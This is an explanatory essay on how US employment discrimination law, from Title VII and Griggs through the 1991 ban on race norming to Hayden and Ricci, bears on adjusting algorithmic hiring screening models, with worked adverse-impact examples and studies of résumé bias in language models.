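# Adjusting a Hiring Screening Model Before It Is Used: What US Discrimination Law Allows and What the Methods Achieve

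## What a screening model does and which law applies to it

A screening model is a program that scores or ranks job applicants so that an employer can decide who goes on to the next stage, usually an interview. It may use questionnaire answers, a recorded video, the log of a computer game or a résumé. Some employers buy a ready-made model, while others pay a vendor to build one from their own staff records. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined 18 vendors, eight of which built models from employers' records. More recently, employers have begun to give résumés to large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

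The builder of a screening model can try it on old applications before using it on new ones. If the trial shows that the model would pass over most applicants from one racial group, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, gives the builder a reason to change it, because an employer can be liable for using a neutral-looking test that screens out one group without good cause. But Title VII also forbids treating anyone worse because of race, and a builder who changes a model after looking at its racial results has taken race into account. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim asks whether builders who consider race to prevent bias against Black people have discriminated against white people.

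### A worked example

An employer holds a file on 1,000 past applicants for one kind of job. Of these, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. Recruiters advanced 400 people from group A to an interview and 60 from group B, so the selection rates were 50% and 30%. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often:

(60 ÷ 200) ÷ (400 ÷ 800) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

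Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests unlawful impact. To reach 0.8 with group A's results unchanged, the recruiters would have had to advance 80 people from group B instead of 60.

A ratio of 0.6 does not prove that anyone discriminated. It could arise because applicants from group B had less of the experience the job needs, or because recruiters marked them down for no good reason. The ratio also depends on the applicant pool. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the same assessment may produce one disparity among recent graduates applying for sales jobs in Michigan and another among warehouse applicants in New York.

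### How a builder makes the model

A computer can't act on an instruction like "find good employees", so the builder first picks a target variable, the measurable outcome that the model will predict. Sales figures, length of stay and supervisors' ratings are all defensible targets, and each favours somewhat different people. In the example, the easiest target to obtain is already in the file: whether a recruiter advanced the applicant. This target also passes on old prejudice most directly, since a model that predicts recruiters' decisions well will repeat them. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, describes an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those rejections may mark down degrees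 from such colleges.

Changing the target can reduce racial disparities. Kim describes Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a health care program that used predicted medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients use less care than equally ill white patients, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. When the researchers made chronic illness the target instead, the racial gap shrank substantially and the predictions stayed about as accurate.

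The builder then needs training data, the records from which the model will be derived. Group B makes up a fifth of the example file but only 13% of those who were advanced (60 of 460). If the backgrounds that go with success differ between the groups, a model fitted to this file will mostly reflect the pattern in group A. The employer also has no job performance data for anyone it never hired. A builder can respond by collecting more records from group B or by giving the existing ones extra weight, which is called oversampling.

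The features are the facts about each applicant that the model may use. Race or sex could itself be a feature, but more often they enter indirectly. A feature can be too coarse. University reputation, for example, is a poor measure of the skills of capable people who did not attend a prestigious university, and some groups attend those universities less often. A feature can also be a proxy, meaning that it is closely correlated with group membership. Barocas and Selbst describe the hiring-software company Evolv, which found that the distance between home and work was among the best predictors of who would quit. Evolv dropped this feature because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept it. There is no agreed test for when a useful feature is too closely tied to race to keep.

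Training then sets the learned weights, the numbers the model uses to combine the features. A simple model might add two points for each year of experience and subtract one for every ten miles of commuting. A mathematical procedure, not a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the scores match the target variable as closely as possible across the training data.

The builder does choose the settings around that procedure, here called parameter choices: the type of model, the set of features, the point at which training stops, or the weight of a penalty for some unwanted result. If the penalty is for unequal selection rates, race or sex enters the training directly. Choices unrelated to race or sex can also change who gets through. Kim notes that training on a different random sample of records can reverse the prediction for some individuals while the model performs equally well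 overall. She draws the legal conclusion that if there is no single correct model, it is hard for a rejected applicant to show that a fairness adjustment took away a place that was otherwise theirs.

The builder then tests the model on records kept out of training, checking its accuracy and, if the records include each person's group, the adverse impact ratio. If the results are poor, the builder returns to an earlier step, often several times.

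Last, the employer sets a cut-off, the score above which applicants go forward. Moving the cut-off can change the ratio without changing any score. Separate cut-offs for groups A and B would equalise the rates, but that is race norming, which Congress banned for employment tests in 1991.

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model may skip most of these steps, because another company has already trained the model, but it still needs to test it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. Acting as recruiters, the models estimated a salary for every version. The average was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, though a good part of that gap came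 from adjectives such as "decisive" and "empathetic" rather than from the name or pronoun. Differences by race were less consistent across models. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which the bias favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. A builder therefore cannot assume which group a model will favour.

### Using race to build the model and using it to score people

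Much of the legal argument depends on when race is used. In training-time use, the builder consults race or sex while making the model, but the model does not receive them when it scores applicants. In prediction-time use, the model receives the applicant's own race or sex as an input. In the example, a builder might use the group column to calculate the ratio of 0.6, find that commuting distance accounts for much of the gap, drop that feature and retrain. The retrained model does not receive the group column, so two applicants with the same features get the same score whatever their group. Raghavan and colleagues found that the vendors who described how they removed bias worked in roughly this way.

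A model with no race column can treat people exactly as if it had one when its other features reveal their race, so the distinction between models that use race and models that don't is less firm than it looks. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) considers the case where a program can work out a person's group from their features. If x stands for the features, z for the group and g for the calculation that recovers the group from the features, then z = g(x). Any rule f(x, z) that uses the group is then equal to f(x, g(x)), which uses only the features.

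A model can rarely infer a protected trait perfectly from other data, and one that infers it only partly may reward features that merely correlate with it. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants to a firm that had always hired on experience alone, with women averaging five years of experience and men eleven. They then trained a model to bring the hiring rates close together without using applicants' sex when scoring them. The model did so by giving credit for long hair, so some short-haired women lost jobs that the original model would have given them, and some long-haired men gained jobs. Kim cautions that someone who used race during training to find proxies, and then used those proxies to keep a group out, would be breaking the law even though the finished model contained no race data.

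### Why deleting race from the data fails

Removing race and sex from the file before training is a technically naive remedy, according to *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), because other facts in the file carry the same information.

Suppose that, in the example, 160 of the 200 people in group B live in the east of the city, but only 80 of the 800 in group A do. Within each group, recruiters advanced easterners and westerners at the same rate. The builder deletes the group column and trains a model on home district alone. Recruiters had advanced 88 of the 240 people in the east (37%) and 372 of the 760 in the west (49%), so the model scores westerners higher. If the employer fills its interviews from the top of the list, everyone interviewed will come from the west. That pool contains 90% of group A and 20% of group B, so the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.6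 to about 0.22. Blinding has made the disparity worse, and nobody can calculate this without the group column. A real model would use more information than home district, so the harm would normally be smaller.

Recent experiments with language models also suggest that résumés can reveal ethnicity and gender without a name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Although none carried a name, language models could identify ethnicity with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.925 to 0.997, and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. For one model, removing the list of languages cut the ethnicity score from 0.972 to 0.130. Across the 18 models tested, hiring outcomes favoured résumés with markers associated with Chinese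 and Caucasian men. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. But *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) reports that gender could still be inferred from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording.

A builder could also remove every proxy. Kim doubts that this is workable, because so much in American life correlates with race that removing all of it may leave no useful model.

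### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. It requires a discriminatory intent or motive, though not hostility. Under Title VII, as printed in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, race generally need only be "a motivating factor", even if the employer also had other reasons.

An employer can be liable for disparate impact, even without intending to discriminate, if a neutral practice screens out one group more than another and the needs of the job don't justify it. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another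 practice that would serve its needs with less impact.

Computer scientists borrowed both terms and changed their meanings. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) observes that machine-learning papers often use disparate treatment to mean any use of the protected trait in a decision, and disparate impact to mean any difference in outcomes. Neither definition is the legal test, because an employer can use a model with no race input to discriminate intentionally, and unequal results can be lawful.

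Suppose the employer in the example trains a model on its file, changes nothing, and gets the old rates of 50% and 30%. A rejected applicant from group B can cite the ratio of 0.6. The employer must then show that the scores predict something that matters on the job, which will be difficult if they predict only recruiters' past decisions.

Now suppose that the builder adjusts the model before launch, so that it advances 380 people from group A and 80 from group B from a similar pool. The number of interviews is still 460, and the ratio rises to 0.84. At least twenty people in group A lose interviews they would have had under the unadjusted model, and any of them could argue that the builder made the change because of race. The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) accepted a similar argument in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, where a city had refused to use the results of a promotion exam because of their racial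 distribution. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls the result a paradox because the builder must ignore the trait to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact.

Kim thinks the paradox is overstated. She first asks whether an adjustment treats any individual worse because of race, and thinks many adjustments made during design do not. Other scholars assume that they do and look for a justification, which is hard to supply under the law.

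### Race, sex and the type of employer

Race is the hardest case in US law. Title VII lets an employer select by religion, sex or national origin when the trait is a genuine requirement of the job, but this exception, as published on govinfo, does not cover race. Even for the traits it covers, the exception is narrow and would rarely help someone adjusting a screening model.

The Constitution widens the difference for public employers only. Title VII generally covers both private and public employers, but the Equal Protection Clause binds only government. Under the clause, a racial classification is unlawful unless it passes strict scrutiny, meaning that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. Courts apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex. The clause gives no claim for disparate impact. A city that adjusts a screening model must therefore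 satisfy both Title VII and the Constitution. The employer in *Ricci* was the city of New Haven, and the firefighters sued it on both grounds. The Court considered the statutory claim first because winning it would give the firefighters all the relief they wanted.

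## 1964–1991: Title VII and the ban on adjusting scores by race

Most of the statutory text that now governs screening models dates from 1964 or 1991. In 1964 Congress made it unlawful for an employer to refuse to hire someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under *The Public Health and Welfare*, title 42 of the U.S. Code, an employer also may not "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of such a trait. Similar rules apply to job referrals by employment agencies and to employers' training programs.

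Section 703(h) of the 1964 Act lets an employer act on the results of a "professionally developed ability test", provided the employer has not designed, intended or used the test to discriminate. Under section 703(j), Title VII does not require an employer to prefer any group merely because the employer's workforce doesn't match the local population. Neither section settled whether an employer with no bad motive could lawfully use a test that rejected most Black applicants.

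### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Supreme Court took up that question in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Disparate Impact*. Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before 1965 the company let Black employees work only in Labor, one of its five departments. The best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Since 1955 the company had also required a high school diploma for jobs in the better departments.

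When the company dropped the racial rule in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to anyone transferring out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of them would have failed.

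Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the work. A vice president testified that the company thought these requirements would generally improve the workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform well and win promotions. The court of appeals found no discriminatory purpose and ruled for the company. The Supreme Court did not disturb that finding but reversed the decision, holding that a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a test has to measure "the person for the job", which a test of general ability does not do unless the employer can connect it to the work.

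The company had relied on section 703(h) because professionals had developed both tests. The Court interpreted that section using the Senate debates of 1964. Senator Tower had first proposed to protect professionally developed tests in general, but opponents objected that this would cover bad tests too. The Senate voted the proposal down and adopted a reworded version two days later. The Court concluded from this history that section 703(h) protects only job-related tests.

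*Griggs* gives a builder a reason to remove a barrier that the job does not justify, but much less support for favouring one group. The Court described "discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority" in the same opinion as exactly what Congress had outlawed.

### The 1978 Uniform Guidelines

Federal agencies then had to work out what counted as proof that a test was job-related. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had issued guidelines in 1966 and the Labor Department in 1968, and by the end of 1976 the government had two conflicting sets. Four agencies replaced both sets with the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000). In June 2026, the Labor Department's copy was still in the eCFR (2026), the government's online edition of its regulations. The Guidelines apply to any "selection procedure",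 from a written test to a casual interview or an unscored application form, so they would cover a program that ranks résumés.

*Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* describes the four-fifths rule as a practical device for directing enforcement towards serious disparities, not a legal definition of discrimination. A gap too small to violate the rule can still be evidence of adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, while a larger gap may not be if the sample is small. For example, if three of six applicants from group A and one of four from group B pass a test, the adverse impact ratio is 0.5, but one more pass in group B would raise it to 1.

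The agencies also said they would normally look at the whole selection process, the "bottom line", before examining its parts. An employer whose test had an adverse impact could therefore offset it at a later stage and usually avoid a government lawsuit, but an applicant who failed the test could still sue.

An employer that found adverse impact had two main options. It could change or drop the procedure until the impact went away, in which case it generally did not have to prove that the procedure worked. Or it could keep the procedure and validate it, which means producing evidence that the scores relate to performance on the job. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

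- **Criterion-related validity** is a statistical link between scores and some measure of job performance, normally significant at the 0.05 level.
- **Content validity** means that the test is a sample of the work itself, such as a typing test for a typist. An employer can't use it to defend a test of intelligence, personality or judgement.
- **Construct validity** requires evidence that the test measures a trait, such as leadership, and that the trait matters in the job.

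Each normally starts from a job analysis, although an employer can use some outcomes, such as error rates, absenteeism and length of service, without a full analysis.

Several of the technical standards resemble advice on training a model. The people studied should, as far as feasible, include the races and sexes found in the relevant job market. Employers should check supervisors' ratings for bias before using them to measure performance. They should also be wary of weights fitted to one sample, because chance patterns make such weights look more accurate than they are. The suggested safeguards are large samples and cross-validation, which means checking the weights on different people. An employer that buys a test remains responsible for it, and the publisher's reputation and promotional literature do not count as evidence.

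Even if a test is valid, the employer should use another procedure if it serves the employer's purpose about equally well and has less adverse impact. A validation study should look for such alternatives, including other ways to use the same scores. Ranking applicants from the top down usually has more adverse impact than screening out those who probably can't do the job, so the employer needs stronger evidence to justify ranking.

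The Guidelines also endorsed some redesign with race in mind. An appended policy statement from 1976 lists steps that may be race- or sex-conscious "in design and execution". One is revamping selection instruments that have not yet been validated, to reduce their exclusionary effects. Adjusting an untested screening model is close to this. But the statement was guidance on affirmative action by state and local governments, and it did not specify how far the revamping could go.

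Another passage covers tests that predict worse performance for a group than its members achieve. The employer may replace such a test, or change how it uses the scores so that people's chances of selection match their chances of success. In 1978 an employer could have read this as permission to set different cut-offs for different groups.

### Weber and Johnson

Employers in this period could also openly prefer people by race or sex, within limits that the Supreme Court set in two cases. The first concerned a 1974 agreement, covering 15 plants, between Kaiser Aluminum and the United Steelworkers union. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary, Kaiser's craft workers were almost all white, and at the plant where the case arose, 1.83% of skilled craft workers were Black, compared with about 39% of the local labour force. Kaiser started training its own production workers for craft jobs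 and reserved half of the training places for Black employees until the Black share of craft jobs roughly matched the Black share of the local labour force.

To fill the places, Kaiser kept separate seniority lists for Black and white employees and took one person from each list for every two vacancies, according to the appeals court's 1977 opinion on Justia. In the first year it chose seven Black and six white trainees. Every Black trainee had less seniority than several white applicants whom Kaiser turned down, and one of them, Weber, sued. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the plan because it was temporary, aimed to remedy past racial imbalance, and did not unnecessarily harm white employees' interests or bar them from advancing, according to Annenberg Classroom's summary.

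*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) applied the same approach to sex and to a public employer. The law professor Jason Bent (2020) reports in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* that the agency's long-term goal was a workforce that reflected the share of women and minorities in the local labour force, but that its short-term goal for skilled craft jobs was three women in 55 expected openings. The agency promoted a woman over a man, who sued and lost. He had kept his job and could still apply for other promotions.

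Bent derives three conditions from the two decisions. The employer must have a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job category. The plan must not unnecessarily restrict other employees' rights or absolutely bar their advancement. A plan that sets aside a specific number of places must also be temporary and used to attain a balance rather than maintain one.

The first condition is difficult for the builder of a new screening model, who may expect a disparity that has not yet occurred. The EEOC's 1979 affirmative action rules help more because they let an employer act on adverse impact "likely to result from existing or contemplated practices". However, these are an agency's rules, and neither *Weber* nor *Johnson* involved a forecast of adverse impact.

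### How race norming worked

Race norming put a preference inside the test score, where few people could see it, unlike Kaiser's preference, which was stated in the agreement. The main example was the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of twelve subtests that the US Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, provided to state job offices. By 1980 the service had concluded from its research that the battery could predict performance in virtually all jobs.

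The service also knew that the scores would produce large disparities. *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994) reports that Black test-takers scored on average about one standard deviation below white test-takers, and Hispanic test-takers about half a standard deviation below. (In a bell-shaped distribution, someone one standard deviation below the average scores lower than about 84% of the group.) An office that referred people in order of raw score would have sent employers few Black candidates, and after *Griggs* employers had good reason to avoid such a test.

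The service therefore scored people within racial groups. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* describes the procedure. A job office first combined an applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad job family. It then converted each score into a percentile, using separate tables for Black, Hispanic and other applicants. Finally, it referred people in order of percentile, without telling employers which table it had used.

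In a made-up example, the ten people in group A's reference sample scored 260, 270, 280 and so on up to 350, and the ten in group B's sample scored 220, 230, 240 and so on up to 310. Two applicants, one from each group, both score 305. The applicant from group A scored higher than five of the ten people in group A's sample and gets a reported score of 50. The applicant from group B scored higher than nine of the ten in group B's sample and gets 90. If there is one vacancy, the office refers the applicant from group B.

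The real tables had effects of similar size. Gottfredson reports that, for one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. In another job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a reported score of 70.

When the Justice Department learned of the practice, it threatened to sue. In 1986 the two departments agreed that the Employment Service would not expand the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* attributes their disagreement partly to the Justice Department's change of policy in 1981, but more to the public's divided views about preferential treatment.

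In 1989, the committee reported that the battery predicted performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3 between scores and supervisors' ratings. It also found some differential prediction, in that a single formula for all workers was more likely to overestimate Black workers' performance than to underestimate it. The committee still recommended keeping some form of score adjustment. It explained why with data on 136 carpenters, using arbitrary cut-offs to classify each as passing or failing the test and as a good or poor worker.

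| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| People who passed the test but worked badly | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The test is unfair to Black carpenters by the standard in the first row, because it would screen out a much larger share of good Black carpenters than of good white ones. It is unfair to white carpenters by the standard in the second row, because white carpenters who passed were more likely to do good work than Black carpenters who passed. In general, no adjustment can satisfy both standards when the test is imperfect and the groups differ in average scores and performance. The committee gave more weight to the first standard because it believed a test's shortcomings should not fall most heavily on people already burdened by discrimination.

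It also offered an alternative to the government's tables, with an adjustment that depends on how well the test predicts performance. If *r* is the correlation between scores and performance, the adjustment removes a share of 1 − *r*² of the gap between the groups. With *r* = 0.3, that share is 91%, so a gap of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.09 standard deviations. Scoring within groups removes the entire gap no matter how well the test predicts, and for a test this weak the two methods give nearly the same result.

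Gottfredson replied that the committee had presented a political preference as a scientific finding. She pointed out that by the committee's standard, any unbiased but imperfect test is unfair whenever groups differ in their average scores. She also argued that the good workers whom the test had wrongly failed would not be the first to gain from an adjustment, because it raises every Black applicant's score and offices refer the highest scorers first. Both points are sound, but they don't show that the other standard is right. The committee itself had said that statistics alone could not settle which use of the test was fair.

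The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned adjusting scores by race. President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a civil rights bill the year before, fearing that it would push employers into hiring by quota. Gottfredson recounts that the vetoed bill's legislative history included the committee's definition of fairness. When this became known, the sponsors of the next bill accepted the ban. The Act added it to Title VII as section 703(l), next to a new section 703(k) on disparate impact.

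### Section 703(k): business necessity and alternatives

Section 703(k) added the *Griggs* rule to the statute, with the order of proof that applies today: disparate impact, then business necessity, then alternatives. The Act does not define "job related for the position in question" or "consistent with business necessity", so courts decide how closely a practice must relate to the job.

The complaining party generally has to show the impact of each practice separately. But if the parts of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. That exception could matter to an applicant rejected by a model with hundreds of interacting features, none of which causes the disparity alone.

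The last step is to determine whether the employer "refuses to adopt" a less discriminatory alternative. Congress tied the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court's decision in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* made disparate-impact claims harder to win. The verb "refuses" suggests that the employer must at least have known about the alternative. The section does not specify who has to propose it, or whether an employer that never looked for an alternative has refused to adopt one.

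Section 703(k) also bars employers from using business necessity as a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. If a builder adjusts a model with race in mind and a court finds that the adjustment was disparate treatment, the employer cannot escape liability by proving that the adjusted model predicts job performance well.

### Section 703(l), phrase by phrase

The one-sentence ban on race norming applies to a "respondent", Title VII's word for the accused party, which may be an employer, an employment agency or a union. It covers conduct "in connection with the selection or referral" of candidates for employment or promotion. The word "referral" plainly covers job offices that used the government's tables, and "selection" is broad enough to include an early screening stage.

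The first forbidden act is to "adjust the scores of" a test. Converting raw scores into percentiles within each race does this, and so does adding points for members of one group, since both change a score the candidate already has. In 2001 a federal appeals court gave the example of adding ten points to every Black candidate's score.

The second is to "use different cutoff scores". The scores stay the same, but candidates from one group need more points to go forward. In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), another appeals court applied the ban to a city that had separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. Physical tests are a partial exception. Bent notes that courts have allowed different standards for men and women, such as thirty push-ups for men and fourteen for women, because they considered the two equally demanding.

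Section 703(l) bans adjusting scores by race even when the employer has a good motive. Bent imagines a city whose written exam predicts success well for white firefighters and whose field test does so for everyone else. The city may not weight the two parts differently by race, even though doing so might make its predictions more accurate. The section also contains no exception for affirmative action. Section 116 of the 1991 Act preserves affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law", which seems to leave *Weber* and *Johnson* in force, but the court in *Dean* held that even a valid plan must comply with the ban. Kaiser could reserve training places under its plan, but the ban would not have let it pursue the same goal by adding points to exam scores by race.

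The third phrase, "otherwise alter the results of", is the hardest to interpret. Read with the two phrases before it, it covers other ways of changing scores that candidates already have, though on its own it might cover anything that changes who passes. The word "alter" favours the narrower reading because it implies that results already exist, and there are none yet when an employer rewrites a question before anyone sits the exam.

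All three acts are unlawful only when done to "employment related tests", a term Congress did not define. Bent contrasts it with the broader "employment practice" in section 703(k), and with the disability statute, which lists "employment tests or other selection criteria". He infers that much of what employers use to choose people is not a test. On his reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could interview white applicants with a school grade average of 3.0 and minority applicants with 2.75, because a grade average is not an employment test. He extends the argument to machine-learning models, which is contested.

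The drafting history supports Bent only in part. As he says, the debates in Congress were about aptitude tests, and no one mentioned anything like a trained model. But while the first bill to address race norming, which Senator Alan Simpson introduced in 1991, referred to "ability tests", Congress enacted the looser phrase "employment related tests". A questionnaire or computer game that produces a score is a test in the ordinary sense, whatever software does the scoring. A score computed from a résumé is a harder case, because the applicant was asked only to apply.

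Finally, the change must be "on the basis of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The government's tables met this condition easily, because the applicant's race determined which table the office used. Suppose instead that an employer lowers the pass mark for everyone from 70 to 65 so that more Black applicants will pass. Race is the reason for the change, but the same mark applies to every applicant, and it is unclear from the wording of section 703(l) whether that reason alone meets the condition.

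## 1999–2013: Ricci and the courts on race-conscious test design

The ban on race norming stopped employers from adjusting test scores by race, but it left open how far race could influence what a test contained. An early case on that question, about police hiring on Long Island, reached a federal appeals court.

### Hayden v. County of Nassau

In 1977 the Justice Department sued Nassau County, New York, for discriminating against Black, Latino and female applicants to its police force. Judge Keith (1999) recounts in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* that the county settled in 1982 without admitting discrimination. From then on, its entrance exams had to either have no discriminatory impact or meet the validation standards of the Uniform Guidelines. The next two exams, in 1983 and 1987, had severe adverse impacts, and the department challenged both. In 1990 the two sides agreed to develop an exam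 together, and each appointed experts to a design committee.

More than 25,000 people sat the committee's exam in 1994. The exam had 25 sections, and the committee decided which ones would count only after people had taken it. It examined how closely the scores from several combinations of sections related to the job and how much adverse impact they had. It recommended a combination of nine sections and rejected the one with the least adverse impact because it was the least valid. The district court approved the recommended combination, and the county scored every applicant on those nine sections in the same way.

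Sixty-eight white and Latino applicants, men and women, sued. They argued that an exam designed to reduce the impact on Black candidates necessarily discriminated against everyone else. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected the claim without a trial. It held that a county may design a race-neutral exam to reduce the disadvantage to minority candidates, and that doing so does not violate the Equal Protection Clause, Title VII or the 1991 ban on race norming.

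The court distinguished being aware of race from treating people differently. According to *Reverse discrimination* (2010), a post on a public personnel law blog, the court accepted that the county had been "conscious of race", but everyone had taken the same test and been scored the same way. *Hayden v. County of Nassau*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes the court's point that intending to remedy the impact of earlier exams is not the same as intending to discriminate. The plaintiffs complained that they would have scored higher if the county had counted the sections it left out. The court replied that even without those sections, they had scored higher on average than the Black applicants who supposedly benefited.

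That reply is weak because an average does not show whether any particular applicant lost a place. A better answer is that nobody has a right to credit for a section that the employer had good reason to leave out. Nassau County also had unusually strong reasons for acting, since it was under court orders and its two previous exams had failed. The most awkward fact for later employers is that the committee chose the nine sections after the applicants had taken the exam, when it could see how each combination affected each group.

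### How New Haven built its exams

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes the process. The city's contract with the firefighters' union required a written exam to count for 60% of the total score and an oral exam for 40%. Under the city charter's "rule of three", officials had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers still on the list. With eight vacancies for lieutenant, for example, only the top ten candidates could be promoted immediately.

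The city paid $100,000 to Industrial/Organizational Solutions (IOS), a company that designs exams for police and fire departments. IOS started with a job analysis for each rank. Its staff interviewed lieutenants, captains and their supervisors, rode along with officers on duty, and then gave questionnaires to most of the department's lieutenants, captains and battalion chiefs. At every stage IOS deliberately oversampled minority firefighters so that the results, which would determine the content of the exams, would not unintentionally favour white candidates.

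The oversampling was limited because the department had few minority officers. Only one of its 21 captains was Black, and about two-thirds of the people who answered the questionnaires were white. The oversampling also applied only to the people who described the job, and IOS did not give any candidate's answers more weight because of race.

Each written exam had 100 multiple-choice questions, drawn from sources that the fire chief and his assistant had approved. Candidates had three months to study and a list of the relevant chapters. The oral exams used hypothetical situations to test skills such as firefighting tactics and leadership, and panels of three assessors marked the answers against checklists.

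IOS recruited 30 assessors, two-thirds of them minorities. All came from outside Connecticut and ranked above the jobs being filled. IOS's vice president, Chad Legel, confirmed that the company chose assessors so that each panel had one white, one Black and one Hispanic member. This used race more directly than the oversampling did, since it affected who sat on a panel, but the firefighters who later sued did not complain about it.

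### The results and the refusal to certify them

The table gives the pass rates and adverse impact ratios. White candidates had the highest pass rate on both exams, so their ratio is 1.

| Exam and group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1 |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
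| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1 |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

All four minority ratios are well below 0.8, though the groups were small. One more Black candidate passing the captain's exam would have raised that ratio to 0.78. But rank mattered more than passing because of the rule of three. The ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant jobs were all white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain jobs. The best-placed Black candidates came 13th and 15th, so none of the 15 vacancies could go to a Black firefighter.

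IOS's precautions therefore did not prevent a large disparity. They may have reduced it, but nobody built a second exam without them for comparison. The evidence from earlier exams is also inconclusive, because Legel told city officials that the gap was in line with previous promotion exams, while the city's lawyer said that previous exams "have not had this kind of result".

The results could not take effect until the city's Civil Service Board certified them. The board held five meetings between January and March 2004 and heard from three outside witnesses:

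- Christopher Hornick, a psychologist whose firm competed with IOS, thought that the 60/40 weighting might explain some of the disparity. He recommended an assessment centre, where candidates act out tasks from the job. But he had not studied the exams in detail, called them "reasonably good", and suggested that the board might certify the results and improve the process later.
- Vincent Lewis, a retired fire captain, had looked at the exams more closely than the others and found the questions relevant.
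- Janet Helms, a professor who studies race and testing, declined to review the exams. She suggested that the job analyses might have favoured white candidates because most of the respondents were white.

City officials urged the board to reject the results. The board split two to two, so the results lapsed and nobody got a promotion. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued the city.

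The lower courts ruled for the city, relying on *Hayden*. The district judge quoted that case's statement about intent and reasoned that the city had treated everyone alike by throwing out all the results. This went well beyond *Hayden*, in which Nassau County had chosen what to count and then used the scores. New Haven had cancelled a finished exam because of who did well on it.

### The strong-basis-in-evidence test

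In June 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion starts from the premise that the city rejected the results because the higher-scoring candidates were white. Despite the city's good intentions, this was disparate treatment unless it had a valid defence. That premise undercuts *Hayden*'s reasoning that a wish to reduce disparate impact is not an intent to discriminate. *Hayden*'s other point, that the county had given everyone the same exam with the same scoring, was not at issue in *Ricci*.

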